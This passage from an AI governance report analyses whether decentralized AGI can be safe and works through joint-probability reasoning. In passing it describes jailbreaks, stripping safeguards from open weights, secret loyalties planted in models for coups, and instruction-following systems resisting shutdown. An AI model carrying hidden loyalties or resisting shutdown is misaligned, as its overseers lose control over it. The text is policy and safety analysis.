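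Owners also differ in how much computing power they have, and most people with access could not build a secret robot army. Herd's attacker hides and grows first, which takes time. Suppose a hidden project starts with 1 percent of everyone else's resources, and its resources double every three months while everyone else's double every six. It would need about 20 months to reach a tenth of the others' resources and about 40 to catch up. Defenders would have that time to find it. But an attacker who could build a catastrophic weapon with a thousandth of the others' resources wouldn't have to grow at all, so the reply depends heavily on how many resources an attack requires.

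### Can obedient systems keep one another in check?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more optimistic. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, he expects developers to learn to build superintelligent systems that follow instructions and report honestly on what they do. He thinks the world can cope with some bad AI if most of the computing power that runs AI serves responsible people and society works to shift the offense-defense balance toward defenders.

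Barak's first condition is about how much computing power people control, not how many people have AI. Ten thousand malicious users with 1 percent of the world's computing power between them might be easier to handle than one malicious government with a third of it. The condition fits a decentralized strategy fairly well, but it gives no reason to expect the responsible side to keep its majority of computing power, and "responsible" is hard to define when the largest owners are rival states.

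More owners also mean more people watching for trouble. If a hundred owners have AGI and one secretly prepares an attack, the other 99 have reason to look for it. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of finding the project, somebody finds it more than 99 percent of the time. The chance falls to 64 percent if only 20 of them look. The owners' chances also wouldn't be fully independent, since those who use copies of the same model will tend to miss the same clues.

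Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a similar, older idea, in which some AI systems criticize and supervise others so that the whole arrangement could be safe even if no single system is. A developer can set up such checks because it controls both the supervising and the supervised systems. In a decentralized world, the supervising systems belong to other people, and if those systems are obedient, they respond to an attack on someone else only as well as their owners choose to.

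Some critics of Herd expect better cooperation because every owner would have a superhuman adviser. If a fight would be ruinous, the advisers would foresee it and suggest a deal that left everyone better off. This argument is most convincing when the owners want things they can share. An owner who wants to rule alone and expects to win may not find any offer attractive. Herd models the situation as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which attacking is each owner's best choice whatever the others do, and nobody can punish it afterward. That model is too pessimistic for owners who would prefer peace to victory, but even they may strike first if they fear that someone else will.

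### Limits that owners can't override

Developers could also build systems that refuse certain orders no matter who gives them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. People already use computers to commit crimes, and an agent as competent as a human expert could do many things that would be illegal if a person did them. Under this proposal, the agent would refuse its owner's order to break the law, as a lawyer should refuse a client's order to forge a document.

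Law is an attractive source of limits for a decentralized strategy because legislatures write it, so AI companies don't have to choose everyone's values. But countries have different laws, and a dictator can make almost anything legal. An AI system that obeyed whatever laws the current government passed would offer little protection against that government.

Rival states could agree on limits instead. In *AI character is a big deal*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) compare two versions of a conflict between two countries. In one, country B threatens physical attacks on data centers. In the other, both countries run their AI under a constitution they have negotiated and can verify. It restricts the use of AI for foreign interference, so country B's government no longer fears that country A will depose it. This requires each side to check that the other's systems follow the constitution and that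 nobody has a second, unrestricted set. MacAskill and Davidson argue that the choice between ethical and obedient AI has large effects, but they don't claim that ethical AI is better.

A limit also has to withstand users who try to get around it. Herd cites reports that skilled people find a jailbreak for every new model within about an hour. He adds that training a model to put more weight on instructions may also make it more obedient to impostors. A commenter on his later post thinks that refusal training creates little more than a reflex and that nobody can list all the harmful requests in advance. The commenter argues that a capable system will have to weigh how its actions affect other people, which requires a good grasp of human values, and that it could also report worrying requests to its hosting company for further review.

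Easy alignment does not make wide access safer if users can edit the model. Researchers have found that people who have a model's weights can usually remove its developer's safeguards cheaply and with little loss of ability. Others are developing safeguards that survive more retraining, but they have not yet shown that these will stop a determined user.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't count on any limit it has built in. Obedience tends to survive publication, because the people who retrain a model usually want it to obey them. A careful company could align its model with the public interest and publish it, and within days anyone who wanted an obedient version could have one. Limits could still hold for closed models, which the company runs itself, but attackers who need an unrestricted model can wait some months for open-weight models to catch up.

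### From obedience to broader values

Herd hopes that obedience will be temporary. In his view, an obedient AGI only has to be reliable enough to help researchers build a system that cares about people in general and would therefore refuse to help a tyrant.

The total risk depends heavily on how long the intermediate stage lasts. If the yearly risk of a catastrophic order stays at 1 percent, the total over 50 years is about 39 percent. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year because safer systems replace the obedient ones, the total never exceeds about 2 percent.

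But the people who own obedient systems have little reason to replace them. They would be giving up power, and an owner who did it alone might end up with a system that refused to fight while the neighbors' systems still would. Some optimists reply that people want AI to act on what they would choose if they knew more, rather than on their momentary orders, so alignment with these deeper wishes should follow soon after alignment with intent. That may be true of most owners, but it doesn't help with an owner whose deeper wish is to rule. And an AI aligned with its owner's considered wishes still acts on the wishes of only one person.

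Herd's route to broader values is fairly centralized. He hopes that the first groups to control AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, use their systems to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits so that other governments accept it. They would then solve the harder alignment problem and hand control to the resulting system. If AGI has already spread to hundreds of owners, either every owner has to make the switch to broader values, or the systems that have switched have to be strong enough to protect everyone from those that haven't.

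### Seizing power without people

The danger discussed so far comes from too many people having obedient AI. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what a few people could do with it. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and those people can refuse, leak the plan or stay at home. If AI systems do these people's jobs, the plotters need only the systems.

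The report for Forethought describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models would keep after the government or the army started using them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

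Barak has a similar worry about what he calls overly obedient AI. He cites Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American surveillance programs; Mark Felt, the FBI official who helped reporters uncover Watergate; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Governments are unlikely to buy AI systems that would act like these men. Barak suggests keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions and requiring government AI to follow the constitution and other laws before anyone's orders. In *rosehadshar's Shortform*, Hadshar also includes rules that AI systems can verifiably follow among her ideas for preserving checks and balances.

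Wide access protects people well against the third route, exclusive access. If opposition parties, courts and newspapers have AI comparable to the president's, a small group finds it harder to outwit everyone else. Outsiders may also be able to detect secret loyalties in a model they can inspect. This is probably the best reason to think easy alignment and wide access go well together. Wide access does much less against the first route, because an army of loyal robots obeys the president even if the president's opponents have good chatbots, and the robots belong to the state however widely the software has spread.

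Easy alignment makes a coup safer for those who attempt it, and therefore more tempting. If alignment were hard, plotters would have a reason to hesitate, because the AI systems they used might keep the power for themselves. In a discussion of the coup report, one commenter argues that a human attempt to take over could also make it very easy for misaligned AI to do so, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

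Outsiders may also gain control of AI systems built to obey someone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that insiders or hackers could take over an automated military. Hacking an autonomous tank does more damage than bombing it, because the attacker can then use the tank. An army of obedient machines therefore has to be very good at recognizing who is entitled to give it orders.

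### Tools that defenders can trust

Trustworthy AI would also help defense keep pace, because defenders need more reliability than attackers do. An attacker who sends an agent into a thousand companies' networks doesn't much mind if it crashes half of their computers. A power company that uses an agent to fix its control software has to avoid crashes, so it has people review the work, which can take longer than writing the fix.

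Suppose a company applies 2,000 AI-written fixes a year, and the agent does something seriously unauthorized in one of every 1,000. The company can expect two such incidents a year, probably too many for it to drop human review. At one in 100,000, it can expect one every 50 years. It might then let the agent install fixes as soon as it has tested them, which would shorten $T_{\text{deploy}}$, the part of defense that AI has so far sped up least.

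The benefit depends on how much reliability costs. Barak compares alignment with encryption, where a slightly longer key makes a code enormously harder to break. If a little more spending improved reliability that much, small organizations could afford it. But if every tenfold reduction in failures cost ten times as much, a water company would have to stop well short of a failure rate of one in 100,000. Barak says nobody knows yet which is closer to the truth.

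An aligned agent can still be incompetent and install a bad fix while trying to protect a hospital. Attackers also benefit from obedient AI, especially in long projects such as making a weapon, where an unreliable assistant could ruin months of work. Defenders still probably gain more than attackers in computer security, because they have to give their tools access to critical systems. They gain less in biology, where defense also depends on physical work such as installing filters in buildings.

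### Trust and the speed of takeoff

Developers who trust their systems can let them do more AI research without supervision, which makes a slow takeoff less likely. Suppose AI does a research task in 5 percent of the time people need, and people then spend 10 percent of the original time checking the result. Research is

$$\frac{1}{0.05+0.10}\approx 6.7$$

times as fast as before. If trust lets them cut the checking to 1 percent, it is about 16.7 times as fast. Ten years of research at the old pace would take 18 months in the first case and about seven in the second. The AI is no more capable, and all of the extra speed comes from checking less.

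Barak sees an even closer connection between easy alignment and fast takeoff. Developers currently find it very hard to train AI on tasks that people can't supervise, such as, in his view, following instructions faithfully in situations too complex for people to check. He thinks they have to solve this problem before AI can improve itself far beyond human ability. If he is right, much of the work that makes alignment easy also makes a fast takeoff possible, and takeoff would be slower if alignment stayed hard.

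A developer that fears falling behind may hand over its research to an AI system before it has good reason to trust that system. Easy alignment would then make the handover much safer but not much earlier. It would speed up careful developers the most, because they would otherwise have waited.

Barak also warns against companies keeping their best models to themselves and using them to train the next ones, since tests inside a company miss problems that ordinary use reveals. He expects competition to help, because when two companies have similar models, the one that releases its model gains customers and resources. A company far ahead of its rivals has less reason to release anything. Having several developers may therefore slow this cycle a little, though it also gives each of them more to lose by pausing.

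### Which kind of alignment does the strategy need?

The strategy needs AI that does what its owner wants in nearly everything, but refuses to help anyone kill large numbers of people, seize power illegally or disable other people's defenses. AI that simply obeys would let any owner order a catastrophe, and would let a ruler do without people who might refuse. Full agreement on human values would be more than enough, but there is little prospect of it.

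That list is short, and people who disagree about religion or taxes could accept most of it. But every part of it is harder than obedience alone, which already has problems. Herd points out that a system trained to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist a new one, because changing its goal would prevent it from finishing. He suggests making shutdown on command the system's first priority, staying open to later instructions its second and the current task its third, though he admits this feels like a clumsy hack. A system that also has limits must decide when an order crosses one, without refusing an ordinary shutdown.

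Limits are also less likely than obedience to pay for themselves, because customers want obedient models and refusals annoy them. Security researchers, for example, complained about refusals in 2026. A developer that leaves the limits out may win those customers, and if it sells to enough people, the limits in other developers' models won't protect anyone from its models. So alignment with limits could fail the cost and carelessness tests even if obedience turned out to be cheap and hard to get wrong.

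The problem may still be manageable for closed models, since a company can add monitoring and correct mistakes after release. No known method makes the limits on open-weight models last. A supporter of decentralization could give up open weights at the most dangerous capability levels and let people rent access instead. Many people could then use the best systems with the limits intact, but a few companies would decide who gets access and what the systems refuse.

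## How likely all four conditions are together

The chance that all four conditions hold depends on the chance of each one and on whether meeting one makes the others more or less likely. For example, renting out access to a model instead of publishing its weights would give up some of the diffusion that a decentralized strategy needs.

### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

The marginal probability of a condition is the probability that it holds, whether or not the others do. The joint probability of several conditions is the probability that all of them hold. The conditional probability of one condition given another is its probability in the cases where the other holds.

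Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. Takeoff is slow in 60 of them, alignment is easy in 50, and both are true in 40. The marginal probabilities are then 0.6 and 0.5, and the joint probability is 0.4. Alignment is easy in 40 of the 60 futures with a slow takeoff, so the conditional probability of easy alignment given a slow takeoff is about 0.67. The conditional probability of a slow takeoff given easy alignment is 0.8, because takeoff is slow in 40 of the 50 futures with easy alignment.

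Two conditions are independent if learning that one holds doesn't change the probability of the other. If slow takeoff and easy alignment were independent, they would occur together in 30 of the forecaster's 100 futures, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. They occur together more often than that, so they are positively correlated.

With four conditions, a forecaster can multiply probabilities without assuming independence, as long as each one is conditional on all the conditions before it. This is the chain rule. If $S$ stands for slow takeoff, $F$ for fast diffusion, $E$ for easy alignment and $D$ for defense keeping pace, then

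$$P(S,F,E,D)=P(S)\times P(F\mid S)\times P(E\mid S,F)\times P(D\mid S,F,E)$$

To estimate the last factor, a forecaster assumes the other three conditions hold and judges how likely defenders are to keep up. The order of the conditions doesn't change the result, but some orders make the probabilities easier to estimate. Someone who put defense first would have to estimate its probability without knowing how fast takeoff was or who had access to what.

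### The highest and lowest possible values

The joint probability can't exceed the probability of the least likely condition, because every future with all four conditions is also a future with that one. There is a lower limit too. If each condition has a probability of 0.8, each is missing from 20 of 100 futures. In the worst case no future lacks more than one condition, so 80 futures lack something and only 20 have everything. In general, if the four probabilities are $p_1$ to $p_4$,

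$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4-3)\;\le\;P(S,F,E,D)\;\le\;\min(p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4)$$

| Probability of each condition | Lowest possible joint probability | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The range is widest where most people's estimates lie. Two forecasters could agree that each condition has a probability of 0.8 and still differ by a factor of four on the probability that all four hold. Each condition would need a probability of at least 0.875 to guarantee an even chance that all four hold.

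If the conditions aren't equally likely, the least likely one matters most. With three conditions at 0.9 and one at 0.3, the joint probability can't exceed 0.3 however the conditions are related, and it is about 0.22 if they are independent. Assuming independence, raising the least likely condition to 0.4 would increase the joint probability to 0.29, while making one of the others certain would increase it only to 0.24. Barnett and Scher expect neither easy alignment nor adequate defense, so for them the joint probability is low whatever they think about takeoff and diffusion.

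### Which conditions go together

The four conditions form six pairs, and the table gives the likely sign of the link within each pair. A positive link means that the two conditions occur together more often than they would by chance.

| Pair | Link | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, fast diffusion | Mixed, probably negative | Followers can catch up before the leader finishes, but the same gap takes more months to close and leaders have longer to entrench themselves |
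| Slow takeoff, easy alignment | Probably positive | Developers get more rounds to find and fix faults, though AI that people trust can speed up research |
| Slow takeoff, adequate defense | Positive | New threats arrive further apart |
| Fast diffusion, easy alignment | Negative | Close rivals skimp on safety, and careless developers get capable models |
| Fast diffusion, adequate defense | Mixed, probably negative | Defenders get better tools sooner, but so do attackers, who have less to deploy |
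| Easy alignment, adequate defense | Mostly positive | Defenders can trust AI with critical systems, though attackers' AI also obeys |

Nobody has measured these links, so the signs are judgments. They suggest that slow takeoff, easy alignment and adequate defense tend to make one another more likely, while fast diffusion tends to make all three less likely. Diffusion affects easy alignment through competition, which influences whether alignment passes the cost and carelessness tests. The number of developers can't change how hard the technical problem is.

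Two conditions can also be linked because something else affects both. Some researchers who compare AI governance strategies make three claims of this kind. Two of them involve timelines, meaning the time until AI can replace a remote worker at any important task.

1. Longer timelines go with a slower takeoff. AI is already fairly capable, so if it still takes decades to reach that level, progress must be gradual.
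2. Harder alignment goes with stronger offense, because defenders can't build reliable AI tools and misaligned systems add to the attacks.
3. Shorter timelines go with stronger offense, because defenses take time to deploy.

The claim about takeoff is the weakest. Progress could be slow for twenty years and then very fast, for example if governments stopped AI research while chips kept improving. When they lifted the ban, developers could run new algorithms on much better hardware. The researchers who make the claim describe this danger themselves when they discuss a moratorium.

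If their claims are right, long timelines make both slow takeoff and adequate defense more likely, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Someone who changed their mind about timelines would then have to revise their estimates of both. None of the three claims is about diffusion.

Even if we knew exactly how likely each of the six pairs of conditions was to hold, we couldn't calculate the probability that all four hold together. For example, if three conditions each hold in 50 of 100 futures and every pair holds together in 25, the conditions in each pair are independent, but all three could hold together in 25 futures or in none. Similarly, wide access might help defenders if their AI is reliable and hurt them if it isn't, and we couldn't see that by looking at any one pair.

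### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the links combine. Suppose there is a probability of 0.5 that the world is in a favorable background state, such as one where progress in AI is difficult and everyone has plenty of time. Slow takeoff, easy alignment and adequate defense each have a probability of 0.8 in the favorable state and 0.4 outside it. Fast diffusion has a probability of 0.4 in the favorable state and 0.8 outside it. Within each state, the four conditions are independent.

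Every condition then has a marginal probability of 0.6, so a forecaster who considered them one at a time would see no difference between them. The probability that the first three hold together is

$$\tfrac12(0.8^3)+\tfrac12(0.4^3)=0.256+0.032=0.288$$

This is a third higher than the 0.216 that independence would give. Adding fast diffusion changes the result to

$$\tfrac12(0.8^3)(0.4)+\tfrac12(0.4^3)(0.8)=0.1024+0.0256=0.128$$

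which is almost exactly the 0.130 that independence would give. The chain rule makes it easier to follow what happened.

| Condition added | Probability given the conditions above it | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Easy alignment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Adequate defense | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Fast diffusion | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| All four together | 0.128 | 0.130 |

Each of the first three conditions is evidence for the favorable state, and when all three hold, the probability of that state rises from 50 to 89 percent. Diffusion is usually slow in that state, so the probability that the diffusion condition also holds falls to 44 percent. If the diffusion condition instead behaved like the other three, with a probability of 80 percent in the favorable state and 40 percent outside it, the probability that all four hold would be 21.8 percent.

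A forecaster who assumed independence would have got nearly the right answer, but only because two errors happened to cancel with these numbers. If fast diffusion had a probability of 0.2 in the favorable state and 1 outside it, its marginal probability would still be 0.6, but the joint probability would fall to 0.083.

Even if we were certain of the favorable background state, the probability that all four conditions hold would be only 0.205, because diffusion is unlikely in that state. Outside it, the probability is 0.051.

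In the example, capability spreads quickly with a probability of 0.6, but the other three conditions all hold in only about one in five of those cases. The probability of fast diffusion with at least one other condition missing is therefore 0.47. This may be the worst kind of failure for a decentralized strategy.

### Asking forecasters

Forecasters could estimate the joint probability directly, or answer the four questions in the chain rule. A survey by Kilian and colleagues comes fairly close to this. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions with 47 possible values in total, which can combine in more than 15 million ways. They asked experts to forecast each dimension, then used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis, a research organization, describes the survey in a post about scenario planning, which means testing a strategy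 against several plausible futures.

Three of the 14 dimensions resemble conditions of a decentralized strategy: how fast AI changes as it becomes more capable, how widely it has spread, and how well technical safety methods carry over to more advanced systems. None of the 14 covers whether defenders keep up with attackers. The method assumes that some combinations are plausible and others aren't, so it doesn't treat the dimensions as independent. Clusters in the survey's forecasts can suggest which combinations experts find natural, but they don't establish how likely any combination is.

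Asking people directly how likely all four conditions are together would also give unreliable answers. Convergence Analysis cites a large survey in which AI experts disagreed widely and gave different answers depending on how the question was worded. In a tournament on existential risks, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) and experts debated for months without converging. If careful people can't agree on single questions, their estimates for four conditions at once would be at least as unreliable. Those estimates would still help show whether two people disagree about a condition itself or about how the conditions are related.

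### Details that make a story convincing

People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

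Readers can make the same mistake with Buterin's story about the virus of 2042. Its air testers, filters and open-source vaccine instructions make successful defense easier to believe in, although each added detail makes that exact story less likely. The same is true of disaster scenarios, since a catastrophe of some kind is far more likely than the exact sequence of events in *AI 2027*.

Listing the four conditions gives some protection against this fallacy, because people have to consider assumptions they might take for granted in a hopeful story. But a list can also lead people to underestimate how likely the conditions are to hold together.

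### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to about 2 percent for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's estimates then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent, and he won the nomination.

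Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to explain Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and multiplying their probabilities. People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, and when they remember, they still adjust too little. For example, it is hard to imagine how much one's view of Trump would change after watching him win four times. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 1 for fear of seeming overconfident. Yudkowsky calls multiplying stages in this way a "doomed methodology" and recommends not using it at all.

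The usual example in AI safety is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), which divides the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the premises before it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, had several experts review the report, and he collected their comments in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Later, 21 superforecasters answered similar questions.

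| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | One reviewer | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
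| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 30% | 1% |

The reviewer left two of Carlsmith's numbers alone and at most doubled each of the other four, yet the result is about six times higher. Carlsmith's own result was similarly sensitive, ranging from about 1 to about 40 percent when he tried low and high values for the premises. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent.

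The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of their overall estimate. The product of the medians doesn't have to match the overall estimate exactly, so this gap doesn't prove that dividing the question into stages lowered their numbers. One of the original reviewers thought the number of premises might have biased him downward. His answers multiplied to 0.4 percent, but he would have guessed a couple of percent.

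Carlsmith tried to check for this bias by merging his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the same three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which multiplies to 77 percent. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Since both used three stages, most of their disagreement is about the premises.

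Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid in itself, because the chain rule is always true. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the blogger Jeff Kaufman defends the method against Yudkowsky, who had criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman had made his probabilities conditional, and he had wanted the answer to be high enough for him to sign up. He accepts that people find it hard to imagine that several unlikely things have already happened, and that an early version of his list had too many ways to fail. But he thinks that working through the steps keeps people from overlooking problems. He notes that companies successfully use the method to predict how many website visitors will become customers.

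The comparison with customers makes forecasting a transition to advanced AI look easier than it is. A company can watch thousands of people go through each step and correct its estimates, but nobody has seen such a transition. Kaufman's argument is still a good reason to estimate the stages, as long as the forecaster also estimates the outcome directly and investigates any large difference between the two.

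The four conditions are open to the same abuse. Defense has to keep pace in computer security, biology, physical security and information, so a critic could split that condition into four, making seven in all. At 0.8 each and assuming independence, their joint probability is 0.21 instead of 0.41, though nothing about the world has changed. A forecaster who gives adequate defense a probability of 0.8 should give its four parts an average of about 0.95 each. Capping each part at 0.8 would lower the estimate for defense as a whole without any new evidence.

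Pessimists can also make this mistake about alignment. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* considers the claim that two dozen things will change between the time when developers can correct AI's failures and the time when failures are fatal. If each change had an independent 90 percent chance of being harmless, the chance that all 24 were harmless would be only 8 percent. But the changes may not be independent, and splitting the transition into so many parts may make success look much harder than it is. Someone could have used a similar list to argue that nobody would ever build an image generator whose pictures people enjoy.

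Listing ways to fail can exaggerate a risk even if the list is complete. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* makes this point about events that can happen in several ways. If a critic lists ten independent ways for a decentralized strategy to fail and gives each a 10 percent chance, the implied chance of failure is 65 percent. If the right figure for each were 2 percent, the chance of failure would be 18 percent. It is hard to tell 2 percent from 10 percent in a question about the distant future, and people who dislike extreme numbers will tend to choose the higher one.

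### Conditions that come in degrees

This report has so far treated each condition as either true or false, but takeoff can last any number of months, and protection can reach any share of the population. The probability of either condition therefore depends on the threshold chosen for it. A forecaster who gives a slow takeoff a 70 percent chance if it has to last two years might give it only 30 percent if it has to last five.

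Fixed thresholds can also make success look less likely than it is, because how fast diffusion must be depends on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to last any time from 0 to 48 months, and followers' lag is independently equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months. If the strategy needs a takeoff of at least 24 months and a lag of at most 6, both requirements are met a quarter of the time. If it instead needs the lag to be at most a quarter as long as the takeoff, that requirement is met half the time. The extra cases include a takeoff of 20 months with a lag of 3, which fails the fixed test even though the lag is only 15% of the takeoff. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a quick defense can similarly make up for a long lag.

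The cutoffs for whether a condition holds can also be too generous. If all four conditions hold only narrowly, there may be no room for bad luck, but a yes-or-no estimate counts that future as a complete success.

### Conditions that the strategy changes

The probabilities also depend on what people do. Convergence Analysis notes that one actor may be able to influence something that another can't. A small country can't do much about the speed of takeoff, for instance, but the American government might be able to. Someone choosing a strategy needs to know how likely the conditions would be if people adopted it, which may differ from how likely they are now.

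In the invented example, the four conditions have a joint probability of 0.128. If governments adopted a decentralized strategy and made fast diffusion certain by paying companies to publish their models, the joint probability would rise to 0.288, as long as nothing else changed. If wide publication also halved the chance of adequate defense in each state, the joint probability would be 0.144, only slightly higher than the original 0.128.

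So it matters whether a correlation reflects a cause. If slow takeoff and adequate defense go together only because long timelines favor both, deliberately slowing down AI might not improve defense. If slow takeoff improves defense by giving defenders more time, a slowdown would help regardless of its cause. Forecasts based on how the conditions usually go together can't distinguish the two cases.

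The early protection that Buterin proposes, such as air filters, would make adequate defense more likely without slowing diffusion or making alignment harder. Subsidies for open models do create conflicts between the conditions. So a supporter can considerably improve the odds that all four hold by choosing which parts of the strategy to pursue first.

### What the rival strategies need

A joint probability of 0.13 or 0.41 isn't a strong objection to a decentralized strategy until someone does the same calculation for the alternatives, which also need several things to go right.

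| Strategy | What has to go right | How the requirements conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A dominant state or coalition | It builds the most capable AI first, aligns it, avoids theft and war on the way, and doesn't abuse its power afterwards | Hurrying protects the lead but harms alignment, and a larger lead frightens rivals |
| An international halt | The major powers agree, inspectors can catch cheats, the halt lasts long enough, and researchers use the time to solve alignment | A longer halt gives researchers more time but also gives cheats more time, while chips may keep improving |

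A skeptic could lengthen any of these lists, just as they could lengthen the list for a decentralized strategy. If each of the three strategies had four independent requirements, each with a 0.8 chance of being met, all three would have the same 0.41 chance of meeting all their requirements. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for one strategy but gives a single confident estimate for another is comparing two methods of estimation rather than two strategies.

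Some of the conditions for decentralization would also help the alternatives, a dominant state or a halt. If alignment is easy, a dominant state is less likely to lose control of its own system, and a halt could be shorter, so evidence that alignment is easy favors decentralization less than it first seems to. A slow takeoff gives defenders time to prepare, but it also gives governments time to negotiate a halt. Fast diffusion distinguishes the strategies more, because it helps keep power spread out but shortens a dominant state's lead and adds parties that a halt would have to include. Someone who is sure that capability will spread quickly should be pessimistic about both alternatives, even if they are also pessimistic about decentralization.

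The strategies also differ in what happens when a condition fails. Suppose a strategy works with probability 0.2, but if it fails, people can switch to another that has an even chance. The total probability of success is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, which is better than a strategy that works with probability 0.4 and leaves no second chance. The researchers who link timelines to takeoff argue that cooperation among several developers is the easiest starting point to move away from, since governments can gradually tighten the rules until they amount to a halt. An arms race is much harder to call off, and a halt that slows only the most careful developers could be worse than no halt.

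The argument applies to a decentralized strategy only while the leading models stay under their makers' control. Even if governments can halt five companies, they can't recall a model that a million people have downloaded. A strategy that relies on open weights therefore loses some of its ability to change course with each new release, before anyone knows whether the other three conditions will hold.

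## Can weaker conditions take their place?

Someone who doubts that all four conditions will hold together can look for a strategy that needs less. Writers on AI governance have proposed replacing a naturally slow takeoff with an agreed slowdown, fast diffusion with access to all but the best systems, complete protection with the ability to recover, and many comparable actors with a few. Each proposal relaxes one condition but adds another, which often gives someone a good deal of authority.

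### Slowing down by agreement

Unlike slow AI progress that has technical causes, an agreed slowdown has to be enforced, and chips and unused ideas can pile up while it lasts.

Buterin's version is more modest. In *d/acc*, he says that if liability rules were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Manufacturers would add a trusted chip to industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would run only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would authorize every device, so governments couldn't exempt a favored company or their own armed forces. He cares about this because he thinks militaries are the most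 likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and safety laws usually exempt them.

The signing bodies could stop AI but couldn't decide who builds it or what it does. This central power is narrow but large, because any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 5 percent chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, such as pressure from a government, the chance of a needless halt would be about 14 percent per year. Requiring only one signature would nearly eliminate that risk, but then a single captured body could keep AI running through an emergency. So the proposal needs institutions that stay independent and use their veto well. Buterin calls it a temporary stopgap.

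AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is much more ambitious. It is a scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario, explains the steps. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centers that both can inspect. They set a common ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

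In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives the plan's four principles: buy time, publish AI research, spread AI broadly and keep the progress reversible. He expects the first two to achieve the third, since other companies and countries will catch up with leaders who move slowly and publish their methods. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a single global regulator.

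Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, almost all algorithms, code and experiments become public. Model weights stay inside the data centers, where a limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data makes them hard to steal. Anyone can buy computing time there and run experiments on unfinished models.

Full transparency could ease the conflict between close competition and careful alignment. A company that finds a risky shortcut gains an advantage today because its competitors don't have it. Under full transparency, they would get it at once. A company that switched to a model that reasons in a form people can't read, for example, would lose the ability to monitor the model, and its competitors would immediately share the gain. Companies could still compete by buying more chips, though, and the group admits that companies might avoid safety research whose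 results would embarrass them.

### What piles up during a slowdown

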